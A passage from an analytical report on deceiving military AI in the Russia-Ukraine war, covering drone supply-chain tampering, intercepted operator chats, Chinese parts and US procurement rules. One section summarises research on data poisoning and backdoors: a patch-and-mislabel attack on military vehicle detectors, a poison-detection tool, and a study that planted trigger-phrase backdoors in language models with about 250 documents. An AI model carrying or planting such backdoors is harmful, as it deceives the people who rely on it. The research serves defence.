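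The hackers passed what they saw to Ukraine's armed forces, which used it to intercept drones and to strike launch sites, command posts and positions of Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit. Unlike the pagers, this access produced results for months. The operation ended when it had "exhausted its intelligence potential", partly because the strikes had destroyed some of what the hackers were watching.

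InformNapalm published screenshots, including one in which an operator reports a normal take-off towards Chernihiv. The operators' software and chats also contained references to a series of drones whose serial numbers begin with the same two letters. Decoys from that series came down in Poland after the September 2025 incursion. The match supports InformNapalm's account but doesn't prove it, because the incursion took place five months before the group published.

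Russia said the drones that entered Poland had strayed, but according to InformNapalm, the chats show that Russia was testing whether Belarusian mobile-phone masts could keep its drones in contact with their operators. Operators' conversations can provide evidence of intent, which Estonian investigators could not get from wreckage. But a government that publishes such evidence alerts the enemy that someone is listening. The hackers shared their findings with NATO partners in September 2025, and the public learned of them only after the operation had ended.

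On 27 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had disabled the network connecting Shahed drones in the north, according to Pozirk's *Ukraine eliminates Russian drone communications in Belarus*. It is not publicly known whether the intrusion contributed to this.

### Why no case involves a perception system

Technical difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that for an attacker with access, breaking into the software around an AI model is often more practical than computing deceptive images. RAND's researchers made a similar judgement when they left network break-ins out of their tests.

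An intruder with access may have better uses for it than tampering with target recognition. An explosion or a list of that night's flight paths helps immediately, while a drone that sometimes misjudges a target is less certain to help. Secrecy also skews the public record toward attacks that can't be hidden, such as thousands of exploding pagers. A weapon with tampered recognition software would appear to have missed for ordinary reasons, and the attacker would want its owner to keep thinking so.

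The cases still show that fighting forces put equipment into service without knowing what is inside it. A hidden fault in a drone's computer could reach its buyer the same way as a hidden explosive, and would be harder to find. Opening one set of the Russian goggles exposed the whole batch, because the explosives were visible and, according to Tass's source, in every set. An inspector looking for a faulty chip may not know what a fault would look like.

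A saboteur of drones has less time than Mossad had. Mossad's walkie-talkies lay unused for ten years and still worked, but Russia alters its Geran drones within weeks of learning something on the battlefield, so it could remove a planted fault by accident long before anyone used it. A fault could remain usable for much longer in an army that keeps the same design for ten years. But fast production also leaves less time for inspection, because a factory that installs a satellite receiver a week before the drone flies can do little to examine it.

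### Who can pose as a supplier

Israel could sell equipment to Hezbollah, which had no comparable way to sell to Israel because Israel makes many of its own weapons and buys others openly from allied governments. This difference had little to do with either side's engineering skill. Sanctions widen it because a buyer that hides its identity cannot easily inspect the factory.

Iran's drone supply chain is vulnerable to tampering. In October 2025 the United States blacklisted a Chinese company for belonging to an illicit network that supplied drones and parts to front companies of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (DroneXL, 2025). *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Chinese electronics and engines still turn up in Iranian and Russian drones despite American sanctions. The sanctions have pushed some of this trade through intermediaries,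 any of which could be working for someone else. There is no public case of anyone tampering with parts on this route.

Intermediaries also make it harder to target a particular buyer with tampered goods. Mossad knew its customer, and when outsiders asked for the pagers, it quoted them a high price to put them off. A Chinese factory that sells motors to a Polish distributor may not know which motors will end up in Ukraine. If it sabotaged the whole shipment, it would harm its other customers and its reputation. The buyer is in greater danger from someone who controls the final supplier and knows where the goods are going.

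A supplier can also do damage without tampering with equipment, by restricting who can use it. In February 2026 SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite network, worked with Ukraine to restrict Russian forces' use of its terminals. Russian personnel looked for Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russians paid crypto to restore Starlink. Ukrainian hackers took the money* that Ukrainian hackers set up fake activation channels, took the Russians' money and collected data on their units and the terminals' locations. Ukraine benefited from SpaceX's cooperation, but it also depends on the company, so a change of policy at SpaceX could hurt Ukraine far more than Russia.

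### Chinese parts in everyone's drones

China is the most important supplier in the war. Nearly every drone on both sides contains materials or components from Chinese factories and refineries, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*.

Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts. Customs data in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) show that direct shipments from China fell from nearly 90% of Ukraine's imported drone parts at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. The true fall in dependence is probably smaller, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Chinese export controls have pushed Ukrainian companies to buy through intermediaries, so Ukraine may know less than before about who has handled some of its parts, even though the figures make it look less dependent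 on China.

Parts made in Ukraine are a clearer improvement. Three years ago, the drone maker Vyriy got nearly 90% of its components from China, but it now gets 70–80% from Ukraine. An analyst told Kullab that manufacturers can redesign domestic parts in days, while changes take months to pass through a foreign supply chain. Making its own parts therefore also helps Ukraine fix weaknesses faster.

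Infrared cameras are much harder to replace. Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million heat sensors a year, and Europe makes about 600,000. These cameras could protect a drone against patterns that deceive it only through colour, so one of the better defences against deception depends on a supplier Ukraine does not trust. An executive at TAF Industries, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that using only Western parts could make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by about as much.

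Experts told Kullab that Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. But Ukraine is more exposed to a Chinese decision to stop selling, because Russia has little reason to fear that Beijing will favour Kyiv. Zelensky described China as "slightly on Russia's side", and added that "slightly" means a lot for a country of its size.

Russia's American chips differ because they come from a country that supports Ukraine, and Russia gets them through resellers. Ukraine records every component it recovers from Russia's jet-powered drones, including serial numbers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). These records can help governments trace and close the routes by which the parts reached Russia.

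### American rules and their price

American drones have the same problem. Even those designed and assembled in the United States often need Chinese parts, because China makes about 60% of printed circuit boards and more than 75% of drone flight controllers, according to LB.ua (2026). In November 2025, a source warned DefenseScoop that a war could cut the United States off from the Chinese motors it uses.

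The Pentagon has restricted these parts in stages. It banned drones with Chinese flight-control systems in 2020, and by mid-2026 it had closed a gap in its rules that let in foreign motors (War on the Rocks, *At a Glance*, 2026). A ban on buying batteries from the Chinese company CATL takes effect in October 2027 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*). A July 2026 executive order made it harder for defence contractors to get waivers for prohibited suppliers (Renshaw, *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*, 2026). A defence supply-chain order that month also covered software (DroneLife, 2026).

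Civilian rules have tightened too. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most wireless devices sold in the United States, barred new models of foreign-made drones and their critical parts. Its fact sheet (FCC, 2025) lists surveillance, data theft and disruption as risks but cites no case of a tampered part. The commission has since exempted some products from outside China and extended those exemptions to January 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). Law360's *Trump Hits Imported Drones With Up To 100% Tariffs* reports that President Trump also ordered tariffs of 25–100% on imported drones and components in August 2026.

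Avoiding Chinese parts has probably slowed American production. After a competition that ended in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 small attack drones for delivery within four and a half months. After more than five months, the manufacturers had delivered 13,440, or 60%. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) thinks a shortage of permitted components is the likely cause. War on the Rocks cites an estimate that Ukraine is aiming for more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026, a rate at which it would build the whole American order in little more than a day.

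Ukraine has chosen quantity over security. In August 2026 it reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union procurement rules to keep buying Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026). The United States can more easily wait for safer parts because it is not fighting for its survival.

Even a strict rule depends on how well compliance is checked. The American government has verified the supply chains of 67 complete drones and approved 135 suppliers of parts, but many other companies report their own compliance. The Pentagon plans to check suppliers on its trusted list by sampling, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The rarer a fault is, the more likely sampling is to miss it. If one drone in 100 contained a forbidden part, an inspector who opened 20 at random would have an 18% chance of finding one.

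These checks also mainly establish where a part comes from, not whether someone has tampered with it. A ban on Chinese parts would not have flagged the paperwork for Hezbollah's pagers, which carried a Taiwanese brand and came through a company in Hungary.

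## Poisoned training data and shared models

Target-recognition software has a supply chain too. Developers often download a detector that someone else trained on public pictures, then train it further on pictures of their intended targets. Anyone who corrupts either set of pictures can affect the finished weapon without touching its hardware.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model misbehaves. The crudest kind makes the model worse at everything, which its developers will probably notice. A subtler kind creates a backdoor, so the model works normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears. In a well-known demonstration that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a poisoned model read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. Unlike an adversarial pattern, which exploits mistakes the model already makes, a backdoor is deliberately trained into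 the model. Ordinary testing can miss it because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

To use a backdoor in a weapon, a deceiver has to change something the developers will train on, perhaps years before a war, and later put the trigger where the weapon's camera will see it. The first step does not always require a break-in. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It describes work showing that outsiders could gain control of some of the websites that host parts of large public datasets. It also warns about insiders, who already have access. At the Chinese technology company ByteDance, an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

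### A test on military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested poisoning on detectors of military vehicles. Public pictures of military vehicles are scarce, so they collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online sources. They added a visible patch to some of the training pictures and mislabelled them, so that two YOLO detectors would learn to mistake anything near the patch for a truck.

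The attack worked less well than it had on civilian pictures. An earlier study had reported success rates of 49% and 76% against YOLOv3 on two civilian collections. The TNO team never got above 29% with the same share of corrupted pictures. When they corrupted more of the data, the success rate rose to 52% in the best case, but the damage became obvious. The model's score on unaltered pictures, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 94 to 72 out of 100. Lighter corruption did less damage, but the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

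In many cases, the models also mistook unaltered vehicles for trucks at least as often as they did vehicles with the patch. Most of the harm therefore probably came from the false labels, and a deceiver would have gained little by displaying the patch. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to this attack, but their results are better evidence of vulnerability to bad labelling. Developers could discover bad labelling by checking some of the labels or testing the model on pictures they know are labelled correctly.

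Subtler methods exist for models that only classify whole pictures. Some leave the labels correct and need much less corrupted data. The TNO researchers warn that the risk would be far greater if someone adapted these methods to detectors, which must also find each object.

### Finding the corrupted pictures

The same team built a tool, also called AutoDetect, to find such patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary scenes rebuilds them well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar patch. AutoDetect measures the error in each part of the picture and flags the picture if the error in any part is unusually large.

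The researchers measured how well the tool ranked poisoned pictures as more suspicious than clean ones. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military pictures and about 0.97 on each of two civilian collections. An existing tool for finding patches scored 0.90 on the military pictures but only 0.63 on the larger civilian collection. Methods for spotting faults in factory products did little or no better than guessing, probably because they rely on every picture looking much the same.

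AutoDetect correctly classified 95% of the pictures in a test on one civilian collection, but half of those pictures were poisoned, which would be extremely unusual in practice. If only 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000 were poisoned, and the tool classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. About five out of six alarms would be false. The tool would still be useful, because a person can check 590 pictures much faster than 10,000, but it would miss five poisoned ones.

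AutoDetect has other limits. It did little better than guessing on very small patches, although these might also be less effective at poisoning a model. The researchers added every patch digitally, so they do not know how well the tool would find one photographed on a real vehicle. They do not expect it to find poisoning that uses no patch. Most of the military pictures were taken from the ground, whereas a drone would take them from above. They also did not test whether a detector trained on the remaining pictures would be free of the backdoor.

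### How much corrupted data a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger training datasets did not protect larger language models from poisoning. Developers had some reason to think they would, on the assumption that an attacker would have to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 corrupted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

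This result does not carry over directly to target recognition. A detector learns from labelled pictures, and the TNO attack had to corrupt a large share of them. Military picture collections can also be small, so a number of corrupted items that would go unnoticed among billions of words could stand out. If a similar result does hold for pictures, it would matter most for the huge public collections used in the first stage of training, because enlarging them would not make them safer.

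The finding is more relevant to software that helps staff analyse reports and choose targets, some of which uses language models. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write in *The Data Is the Target* that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting such decision-support systems, and that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. But Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and today's leading models are probably far larger.

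### Why an intruder might not bother

No battlefield case of data poisoning is publicly known. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests that used the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks. There could still be cases that nobody has recognised.

Attackers use AI repositories mostly to distribute ordinary malware, which doesn't require changing what a model has learned. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The files could run harmful code on the computer of anyone who opened them. Similar files were still turning up a year later. In late 2022, someone uploaded a fake version of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The fake version stole data from the computers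 that installed it.

These cases support Smith and Ingram's argument that ordinary intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack on a model. The network-security paper *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients, the calculations behind many adversarial patterns, to get past intrusion-detection software. This finding is about deceiving a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

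Poisoning would also take trial and error, because the TNO results varied unpredictably between models and settings. An attacker could seldom test the poison on the enemy's own model, and might wait years to learn whether it had worked.

The best argument for poisoning is that it can last longer than the intrusion. Changing passwords and repairing the network after a break-in does not fix a model that has already learned from corrupted data. Researchers have shown that backdoors in image models can survive retraining for a new task. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. If the corrupted pictures stay in the archive, the next model may learn the same backdoor, even if it has a new design and runs on a different drone.

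Retraining is therefore less reliable here than in RAND's radar test. Engineers in that test had examples of the interference they wanted the model to resist, but a user who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples to train on. Further training on clean data may still help. In the language-model experiments, it slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had introduced it.

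### When both sides use the same model

Rival militaries often start from the same public material, as the similarities between Russia's V2U and Scaleout's test drone suggest. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Russia is using American AI to make drones. According to the TNO team, military developers increasingly use public datasets and pretrained models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible.

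A flaw in training data or models that both sides use may expose them equally, but it does not give them an equal ability to exploit it. Suppose one army secretly corrupts a public dataset that both armies use. Only that army knows which input triggers the flaw, and it can train its own weapons on a clean copy. The other army does not know that it has anything to repair.

The army that planted the flaw can lose this advantage by using it, so a backdoor, like a new decoy, is probably most valuable the first time it is used. If the enemy's drones repeatedly ignore vehicles with the same marking, the enemy may notice the pattern or capture one of the vehicles. It can then remove the affected pictures from its training data and use the same marking against any opposing weapons that still have the flaw.

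The other side might also find the trigger first. One of the main methods in the IARPA programme, and arguably its most successful, reconstructs a backdoor's trigger from the finished model, but it needs a lot of computing power and can raise false alarms. An army with a good laboratory therefore has some chance of finding the trigger, while one that relies on a downloaded detector has almost none.

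Flaws that nobody planted are more evenly shared. Models pick up misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues found that deceivers could exploit some of these much like deliberate backdoors. Either army can look for such shortcuts by testing the public model on its own computers. The two armies may not stay equally exposed, though, because each continues training the model on different pictures, which could remove a shortcut from one army's detector but not the other's.

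Defensive tools can also depend on shared data. The TNO researchers trained AutoDetect's autoencoder on COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images that developers also use to train detectors. If someone had corrupted COCO, AutoDetect might have learned to treat the corruption as normal.

Shared chips and commercial models introduce a third party, the supplier. If someone found a flaw in Nvidia's drone computers, Ukraine could ask the company for help, but Russia, which buys them through resellers, probably could not. Bresnick and Probasco note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. A company that runs such a model on its own computers can repair it for every customer at once or cut off a particular customer, but it can't do either for a model that an army has already downloaded.

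### Armies with their own pictures

An army can rely less on public data by building its own archive of training images. Outsiders then have fewer opportunities to corrupt the data, and the enemy cannot download the images to look for shortcuts a model might learn from them. But employees or contractors still have to collect and label the images, and a dishonest one could corrupt them in ways an outsider could not.

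The enemy also has some influence over what the army photographs. Liezenga and colleagues point out that it could put patches on vehicles or buildings it expects the army to record. But it would not control the labels, and the researchers' attack depended on false ones, so accurate labelling by the army's own staff would provide some protection. Systems like Scaleout's, in which units share changes to a model but not their recordings, could make poisoning harder to trace because no central office sees all the pictures.

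In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison its rivals' training data to gain an "asymmetric advantage". He reasons that poisoning is cheap, while detecting it and repairing the damage is expensive. That would give an advantage to anyone who poisons data, not just the United States. Conti also calls the threat reciprocal and says the United States is "particularly vulnerable" because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He cites no case of poisoning in war.

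He also argues that poisoning could work by destroying trust, since an army that doubts its targeting software may return to slower human decisions. A rumour of poisoning might have some of the same effect, even if no data had been corrupted. An army with a trusted set of test pictures could check its models and keep using those that passed, although passing would not rule out a backdoor.

Even a small army could run some of these checks. AutoDetect needed only 99 clean military images to learn what normal errors looked like, because its autoencoder had already been trained on civilian scenes. A few people could inspect that many images by hand in a day.

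## Which side is more exposed: the arguments

Scholars and officials disagree about which side is more vulnerable to deception. Some of their arguments imply that the most advanced militaries are, because they depend most on machines. Others imply that poorer militaries are, because they are less able to test and repair their machines. Most of these writers made their case before Russia and Ukraine began using autonomous weapons in large numbers, so they had little wartime evidence.

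### Weapons turned against their makers

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues in *Subverting Skynet* (2022) that an enemy could disable autonomous weapons or even turn them against their makers. He reasons that the software rules that control such a weapon inevitably contain flaws, and that an enemy who finds one can make the weapon behave in ways its makers did not intend. The enemy could alter the algorithm during design, poison the training data, or change the physical objects the weapon responds to.

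Maschmeyer sees no technical fix at present. He suggests using counter-intelligence to catch tampering and keeping human forces strong enough to overpower weapons that go rogue. Both measures would make the weapons less useful. The weapons would not save many soldiers if an army had to keep enough troops to defeat them.

The side that relies more on autonomous weapons runs the greater risk only if both sides are equally good at subverting each other's weapons. An army with 1,000 autonomous weapons and an unskilled enemy may be safer than one with 100 and a very capable enemy.

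The best objection comes from Maschmeyer's own earlier work. *The Subversive Trilemma* argues that subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in a system to make it harm its owner, forces a trade-off between speed, control and intensity (the amount of damage and the number of targets). An intruder in a hurry usually does less damage or has less control over it. Maschmeyer tested the idea on five disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine before the full-scale invasion. They brought limited strategic benefit, although Russia was a leading cyber power and Ukraine a much weaker opponent. Israel's exploding pagers also fit the pattern, because they injured thousands of people but took about two years to prepare.

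The trade-off comes from the need for secrecy. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, extends it to other deceptions that rely on secret manipulation. He contrasts them with bombs, which are just as destructive when the victim knows they are coming. His objection is therefore strong for poisoned data and tampered chips, which lose most of their value once the user discovers them. It is much weaker for the methods common in Ukraine. Russia knows that Ukraine spoofs its drones, and Ukraine knows that Russia sends decoys, yet both methods still work.

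Some critics doubt that the trade-off will last. Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors, including artificial intelligence and the possibility that governments will take bigger risks when the stakes are higher. Maschmeyer replied that new technology might change the terms of the trade-off but was unlikely to remove it.

Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, blames the trade-off on how the American military has organised its cyber forces. Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with more than 20 years in the field, writes that US Cyber Command's operational force has about 6,200 people, but only dozens can build and modify tools during an operation. He says only this group consistently achieves speed, control and intensity together, and he wants to build their skills into AI agents that everyone else can use.

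Neslony argues from experience and offers no measurements. He also accepts that attacks on well-protected targets, such as the one that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, take months or years to develop. Breaking into a weapon's internal software is probably more like those attacks than like his example of locating a hostage within 30 minutes. If he is right about AI agents, the first militaries to benefit may be those that already have expert hackers to learn from. Subversion would then be faster, but militaries would be less equal in their ability to use it.

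### Having more to lose

*Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider 2016) describes a "capability-vulnerability paradox" in which digital technology makes a military more effective but also gives it more to lose if the technology fails. Schneider calls a state digitally enabled if it uses this technology but can fight without it, and digitally dependent if it cannot. In 2016, Japan, South Korea and Iran were digitally enabled. Few if any states were fully dependent, but the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving toward dependence. The paradox therefore applies to China as well as to Western countries.

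One of Schneider's examples is the radar that guides the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. A digital upgrade raised the system's advertised chance of destroying its target from 50% to 72–99%. The upgraded radar is easier to operate and can counter jamming and spoofing automatically, but it also connects to a network that an enemy can attack. Crews who have trained only on the new displays may be unable to notice a deception and override it.

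Those figures also show why having more to lose does not necessarily make a military worse off. Suppose an enemy can sometimes disable the digital system completely but can never disable the old one. At 72%, the digital system is still better on average if the enemy disables it less than about 31% of the time, because 0.72 × 0.69 is about 0.5, the old system's rate. At 99%, the enemy would have to disable it about half the time to erase the advantage.

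An average can be misleading, though, because the enemy chooses when to attack. It could leave the radars alone for years and then disable all of them on the night of an air raid. In 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a target in Syria without any reaction from Syrian air defences. Schneider cites reports that Israel may have used a cyber attack, while Maschmeyer notes that some analysts credit ordinary electronic warfare. In either case, Syria's radars could have performed well on average that year and still failed during the raid.

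A military can avoid dependence by keeping older equipment and practising manual methods. Schneider recommends this but admits that it is expensive and takes training time away from better weapons. In 2016, American nuclear command systems still used floppy disks, which made them inefficient but harder to attack through a network.

The paradox therefore applies to militaries that give up their alternatives, and these are not always the most advanced militaries. A poorer country may build its forces around cheap drones because it cannot afford enough of anything else, while a rich country can afford artillery and crewed aircraft as well. Ukraine, for example, may depend more on its one-way attack drones than the United States does on its own.

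In a later version of the argument, Schneider writes that instability comes from dependence combined with an enemy's ability to exploit it. This is the condition that the argument from *Subverting Skynet* needs. Schneider also thinks this combination gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The weaker side may want to cripple the stronger side's networks, and the stronger side may want to act while they still work.

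### What money buys

Rich militaries can buy several kinds of sensor, hire more testers and retrain their models more often. If the advantage goes to whoever repairs faster, as RAND's researchers expected, poorer militaries should be more exposed.

Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute make a related case in an article for the Modern War Institute. They identify data and trained people as the critical resources for military AI. They doubt that the United States has an advantage in data, given its privacy laws and social norms, and they leave open whether it can recruit enough experts.

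Privacy rules probably matter less for a weapon that looks for tanks than for software that analyses people. The most useful pictures for such a weapon come from the battlefield, and a rich army at peace has few of them. Russia and Ukraine have had years to collect them, and their engineers have learned from real attempts to deceive their weapons. The United States could pay for a larger archive, but its pictures might not be the kind the weapon needs.

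More expensive weapons also tend to be more complex. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University told a conference in 2019 that a modern F-16 fighter engine has about 5,000 sensors, each of which could be an entry point for false data or malicious code, according to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. Schneider describes an American intelligence-processing system that army testers judged too complex, unreliable and "not survivable". A cheap drone with one camera may be easier to deceive, but engineers have far fewer parts to check when something goes wrong.

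Wealth also does not guarantee speed, as Russia's quick changes to the Geran and slower American procedures suggest. But a government can suspend slow procedures in a war much more easily than it can build a laboratory or an infrared camera factory at short notice. The resources argument is therefore more convincing for a long war than for the first few weeks of one.

Poor countries may also need less money if they are defending rather than attacking. *Swords and Shields* suggests that defensive autonomous weapons should be cheaper than offensive ones, because they can stay in one place and work on a battlefield their owner already knows. This adds to the advantage Ukraine has had in spoofing drones from fixed sites.

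### Who accepts more errors

A government that tolerates mistakes can field a weapon before testers have found all its weaknesses, and its enemies may find the rest first. On this argument, the side that accepts more risk gets its weapons sooner, but they are deceived more often.

American officials have said that their rivals are more willing to take such risks. At the same 2019 conference, Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency predicted that rival militaries would "accept more risk than the US is going to accept", which he thought would give them an advantage, at least at first. The article, which is mainly about Russia and China, offers no evidence for his prediction. It also cites Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who thought the two countries wanted automation to strengthen central control, while the United States wanted it to help individual pilots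 and sergeants. These are American descriptions of other countries, from speakers who were encouraging an American audience to believe it could win.

Russia's behaviour partly supports the claim. It sent the Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, to Syria, where it had trouble spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving, according to *Swords and Shields*. More recently, Russia tested drones that select their own targets over a Ukrainian city. But Ukraine has also taken risks: it has kept buying Chinese parts that it does not trust, and one Ukrainian developer claims to have tested drones that could kill without human oversight. Both countries are at war and short of time, which may explain their choices better than any difference in national attitudes.

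The United States has also accepted weaknesses in its weapons, as the Pentagon's cyber tests showed in 2014. *Time for a Counter-AI Strategy* (2020), an article in a US Air Force journal, describes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy as an effort to stay ahead through faster innovation and adoption, and also describes China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both governments wanted to move quickly, but those goals don't show how many errors either would accept in a weapon. China has not fought a major war in decades, so it has no combat record to compare with Russia's.

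Chinese military writing gives a clearer idea of what China might attack. Schneider quotes the 2015 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, which states that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war". This suggests a preference for attacking an enemy's networks early. But the passage is about cyberspace in general, so it is weak evidence about how China would deceive an autonomous weapon and no evidence about how reliable China would require its own weapons to be.

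American officials have been at least as open about wanting to exploit these weaknesses. At the 2019 conference, a Pentagon technology official talked about attacking an enemy weapon's autonomy as well as the machine itself. Wager called autonomy a weak point for both sides but an opportunity for the United States. Such statements are evidence that Americans see the vulnerability as mutual but expect to be better at exploiting it.

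Even if one government accepts more errors, its weapons may not remain easier to deceive. Engineers can learn from early failures if they can recover the data. Shaneman advised militaries to keep adjusting their algorithms because an enemy can study one that stays the same. A military that waits for a nearly perfect weapon may have less practice at changing it.

How much error a side tolerates also affects what an enemy gains by deceiving its weapons. Russia's drones over Kyiv could be easy to deceive, but Russia would lose little if it is content to hit almost anything there.

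### What happens as both sides spend more

The advantage may change as both sides put more effort into finding flaws, though the arguments so far treat it as fixed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the relative ease of attacking and defending, and concludes that extra spending by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

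They illustrate this with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies used disinformation to hide where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops over many possible sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have been able to defend all of those sites, and the deception would have mattered less.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a weapon's software contains *N* flaws. The deceiver finds *A* of them and the user finds and fixes *D*, with neither side knowing which ones the other has found. If their discoveries are independent, the deceiver can expect to have this many working flaws:

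*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table shows the result for software with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the deceiver can still use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When each side finds only two flaws, they will probably find different ones, so the user's repairs barely affect the deceiver. When each finds eight, the user has already fixed most of what the deceiver discovers. The deceiver does best when each side finds half the flaws.

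The formula can also compare a richer army with a poorer one. Suppose both use the same downloaded software, each fixes every flaw it finds in its own copy, and the richer army puts in twice the effort.

| Flaws found by the richer and poorer army | Flaws the richer army can exploit | Flaws the poorer army can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 and 8 | 2 | 0 |

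In the last row, the richer army has already found all ten flaws, so doubling its effort again makes no difference. Both armies started with identical software, but the richer one is always less exposed. Its relative advantage also grows as both spend more, from less than three to one in the first row to six to one in the second. In the third, the poorer army has nothing left to exploit.

Dependence could still reverse the result. In the second row, the richer army would be more exposed overall if each flaw did more than six times as much damage to it as to the poorer army. That could happen if only the richer army had given up its other weapons. So the resources and dependence arguments can both be correct, even though they seem to point to different sides.

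The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but software updates can introduce them, and both armies in Ukraine change their drones often. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools will decisively favour defenders only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They add that such tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the weapon's user, who could fix them.

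Mistakes in image recognition are harder to fix than programming errors because they do not form a short list that someone can work through. Retraining the software may protect it against one kind of pattern and leave it open to another. If attackers can always find another pattern, more spending may never give users the advantage that the model predicts at high levels of effort.

Decoys work differently, by spreading the defender's interceptors across more targets. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a model of missile defence in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting, and faces 50 armed drones. It can fire two at each, so 9% of the drones, or 4.5 on average, get through. If the attacker adds 50 decoys that the defender cannot recognise, the defender can fire only one interceptor at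 each target, and an average of 15 armed drones get through. Doubling the number of interceptors, armed drones and decoys doubles that average to 30.

In this model, extra spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same is probably true of real missile defence, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough of them to block every missile. They are less sure about swarms of defensive drones, which might be able to coordinate, hover near a target and stop several attackers in turn. An interceptor drone that destroys itself on its first target is more like an interceptor missile, so buying more of them may not eventually favour the defender.

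### How to tell the arguments apart

Most of these arguments could be true at once because they concern different things. Resources mainly affect how often an enemy can deceive a weapon and how long repairs take. Dependence affects how much damage each deception does. Risk tolerance affects when a military exposes its weapons to the enemy. The trade-off Maschmeyer describes limits what the enemy can do in secret.

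The arguments conflict when someone uses one of them to predict which side will suffer more overall. Different observations would then count for or against each argument.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users risk most from subversion | Enemies repeatedly turn weapons against their owners | Secret attacks remain slow, rare or unpredictable |
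| Dependent militaries lose most | The same failure stops more missions in units without alternatives | Units with and without alternatives lose equally |
| Poorer militaries are more exposed | Richer ones consistently repair the same flaw sooner | Repair times depend mainly on procedures or combat experience |
| Accepting errors leads to more deception | Weapons fielded early fail more often under the same deception | Early users learn faster and soon do better |
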